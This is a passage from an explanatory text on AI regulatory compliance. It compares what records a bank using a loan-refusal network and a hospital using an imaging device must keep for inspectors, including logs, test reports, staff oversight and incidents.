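An inspector could pick one refusal from the previous year and ask the bank to reproduce it. The bank would need the applicant's data as they stood on the day of the refusal, the same version of the network and the reference group used to produce the stated reasons. A dispute over an explanation can last for years, so the bank should keep its logs beyond the six-month minimum, but only for as long as it can justify under the GDPR, which forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

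The hospital has less to produce because the device company holds the technical file. Its own records should show that it used the network as instructed:

| What the inspector wants to know | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply | The network's classification, the date it went into service and later design changes | The device's certificate and declaration of conformity, and the installed version |
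| Whether the system meets the requirements | Technical file, self-assessment, declaration of conformity and EU registration | The device company's contact details, so that the inspector can request the file |
| Whether explanations match the model | The full test report, including failures, and validators' reviews of the explanation tool | Test results from the company and any local checks |
| What staff see | Instructions for use and a copy of the loan officer's screen | Instructions for use, score thresholds and display settings |
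| Whether staff can oversee the system | Loan officers' training, authority and results on files with planted errors | Radiologists' training, authority and results on images the network got wrong |
| Whether they do | Overrides, the reasons for them and how the loans turned out | Rejected findings, if the software records them |
| What happened in one case | Input data, logs, model version, reference group and reruns | The image, scores, coloured area, logs and final report |
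| What affected people learned | Notices, refusal letters, evidence for each statement, requests and reviews | Information that national law requires, and replies to requests for data |
| Which risks it considered in advance | Fundamental rights and data protection assessments | Data protection assessment |
| What went wrong | Complaints, monitoring results, serious incidents and corrections | Faults and incidents it reported, and any periods when it switched the system off |
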